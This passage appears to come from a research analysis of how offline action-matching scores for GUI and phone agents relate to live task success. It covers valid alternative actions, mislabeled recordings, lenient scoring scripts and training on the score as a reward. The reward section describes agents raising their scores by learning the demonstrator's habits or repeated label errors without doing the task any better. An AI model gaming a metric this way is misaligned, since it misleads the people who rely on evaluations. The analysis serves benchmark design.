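Live results are unstable, which limits how well any score can predict them. With no deliberate randomness in its settings, an OpenCUA model completed 20.1% of tasks in a single attempt of up to 50 steps and 38.6% at least once in 16 attempts. Tiny differences, such as the system date, were enough to change the result. In other runs, which allowed slight randomness, the agent sometimes reopened a closed browser tab with a keyboard shortcut and sometimes went through the history menu. Both routes are valid, but the menu route takes many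 more steps and more often ends in failure for that agent.

### How common valid alternatives are

None of these comparisons includes η. AndroidControl offers an indirect clue to it because each step has two instructions. One describes the whole task. The other describes only the next step, such as clicking the confirm button, and so reveals what the demonstrator did.

| Agent | Matched, single-step instruction (%) | Matched, whole-task instruction (%) | Gap (points) |
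|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.2 | 61.3 | 24.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 82.9 | 56.5 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 83.9 | 58.8 | 25.1 |
| GUI-Libra, 8 billion | 88.9 | 64.3 | 24.6 |

At about a quarter of steps, these agents can carry out the demonstrator's action when told to, but choose a different one when left to decide. Some of those choices are planning errors and others are valid alternatives that the score counts as wrong, so these false negatives lower the agents' scores at no more than roughly a quarter of steps in these recordings. The share of states with more than one valid action could be much larger, because an agent can also match the demonstrator where other actions would have worked.

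Success on live tasks suggests that many mismatches are harmless. GPT-5 completed 48.7% of AndroidWorld tasks. If each task took ten steps and any invalid action made the task fail, GPT-5 would need to choose a valid action 93% of the time to reach that rate, but it matches only 61.3% of the logged phone steps. Repairable mistakes and differences between the two sets of tasks explain part of this gap, but valid actions that differ from the demonstration probably explain some of it too.

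A direct measurement would take little time. The larger GUI-Libra model fails to match the demonstration on about 142 of the 398 phone steps in the test. At the 39 seconds per sample that annotators needed for LiteGUI, one person could judge all of these steps in about an hour and a half. Yang and colleagues expect matching scores to be predictive when η is stable across models, and repeating the measurement for several models would show whether it is.

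### Wrong labels and lenient scoring

Errors in the recordings affect the score in the other direction. The estimate that roughly 20% of AndroidControl steps have a wrong action type or location appears to come largely from a model's judgment. Yang and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-32B to check whether the recorded action in each of 500 sampled steps fitted its single-step instruction. They kept 398 steps and removed the other 20.4%. If the model wrongly rejected some difficult steps, the true error rate is lower and the cleaned test is easier than the original.

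If 20% of the labels are wrong, a perfect agent would score only about 80%. Random errors lower each agent's score in proportion to how often it is right, so the ranking stays the same. But an agent trained on recordings with the same recurring errors can learn to reproduce them and score higher than a more accurate agent. Wrong labels also violate the theorem's assumption that every demonstrated action is valid. In the example with M at 0.9 and η at 0.08, suppose 5 of the 90 percentage points come from matching wrong labels. Then only 93% of the agent's actions are valid, and the bound falls from 0.8 to 0.3.

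The scoring program can add false positives even when every label is correct. *Bel* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules used to test GUI-R1, a family of agents trained with reinforcement learning. A click counts as correct if it lands within 14% of the screen from the recorded point. Typed text, a scroll direction or an app name counts as correct if its word overlap (F1) with the recording is at least 0.5. The type of action doesn't affect the result.

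If each row in a list of flights takes up 10% of the screen's height, a tap on the flight above or below the right one passes. So does a long press on the right flight, even if it opens a menu instead of selecting the flight. Yang and colleagues similarly criticize fixed distances because buttons vary greatly in size. Their own phone test finds the screen item nearest to the click and checks whether it is the recorded target.

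According to Fan and colleagues, GUI-R1's script also drops a category of actions from the total if the agent gets none of them right. Suppose a test has 80 taps and 20 scrolls, and an agent gets 60 taps right but no scrolls. If the script pools all the steps, the agent scores 60 out of 80, or 75%. If it then gets one scroll right, its score falls to 61%, because all 100 steps now count. Fan and colleagues kept such categories in the total. They also found that requiring the right action type increased their method's average advantage, so its gains don't depend on ignoring the type.

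These differences make it unsafe to compare matching scores from different papers. Within one paper, lenient rules may still rank agents sensibly if the agents make similar mistakes.

### When the score becomes the reward

If matching scores correlate with success across finished models, the score can help to choose between those models. But training a model to raise its score may not raise its success by the same amount, because training can change how the two are related. The next table illustrates this with the four fields of the flight form. The first three agents fill in the fields in no preferred order and differ only in how often they type a wrong value. Any wrong value makes the form fail.

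| Agent | Wrong values | Matching score | Forms completed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preferred order | 0% | 52% | 100% |
| No preferred order | 10% | 47% | 66% |
| No preferred order | 20% | 42% | 41% |
| Third agent after learning the demonstrator's order | 20% | 80% | 41% |

Matching and success correlate almost perfectly across the first three agents. The third agent then learns the demonstrator's order but still types as many wrong values as before. Its success stays the same, but its matching score nearly doubles, making it look far better than the agent that never makes a mistake. Real training would probably also reduce the wrong values and so raise success, but the score would exaggerate the improvement.

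Testing an agent on recordings it didn't train on reveals some of these problems. When the GUI-Libra models trained without a KL penalty began to get worse, their scores on the test steps would have shown the decline without a live run. But if the people who made the test recordings have the same habits as those who made the training recordings, an agent that learns those habits will score higher on both, even if it has become no better at the task. Only live runs, or test steps that accept other valid actions, would reveal this lack of improvement.

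Training with matching rewards lowered a distilled model's live success in the LiteGUI experiment but raised live success in the GUI-Libra and UI-S1 experiments. The effect of optimizing the matching score therefore depends on the model and the method, and a correlation between score and success measured beforehand isn't enough to predict it.

Using the score to adjust only a few settings is less risky than training on it, because a few settings leave little room to exploit flaws in the score, while a training run can adjust billions of parameters. Fan and colleagues tune two thresholds and leave the agent's weights unchanged. At each step, a separate decision model estimates the probability that each of several candidate actions is correct, and the thresholds determine when to replace the agent's first choice. The researchers chose the thresholds for one agent by its score on logged phone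 steps, under GUI-R1's lenient rules. They then used the same thresholds with two other agents on two sets of live tasks, and success rose significantly in all four combinations.
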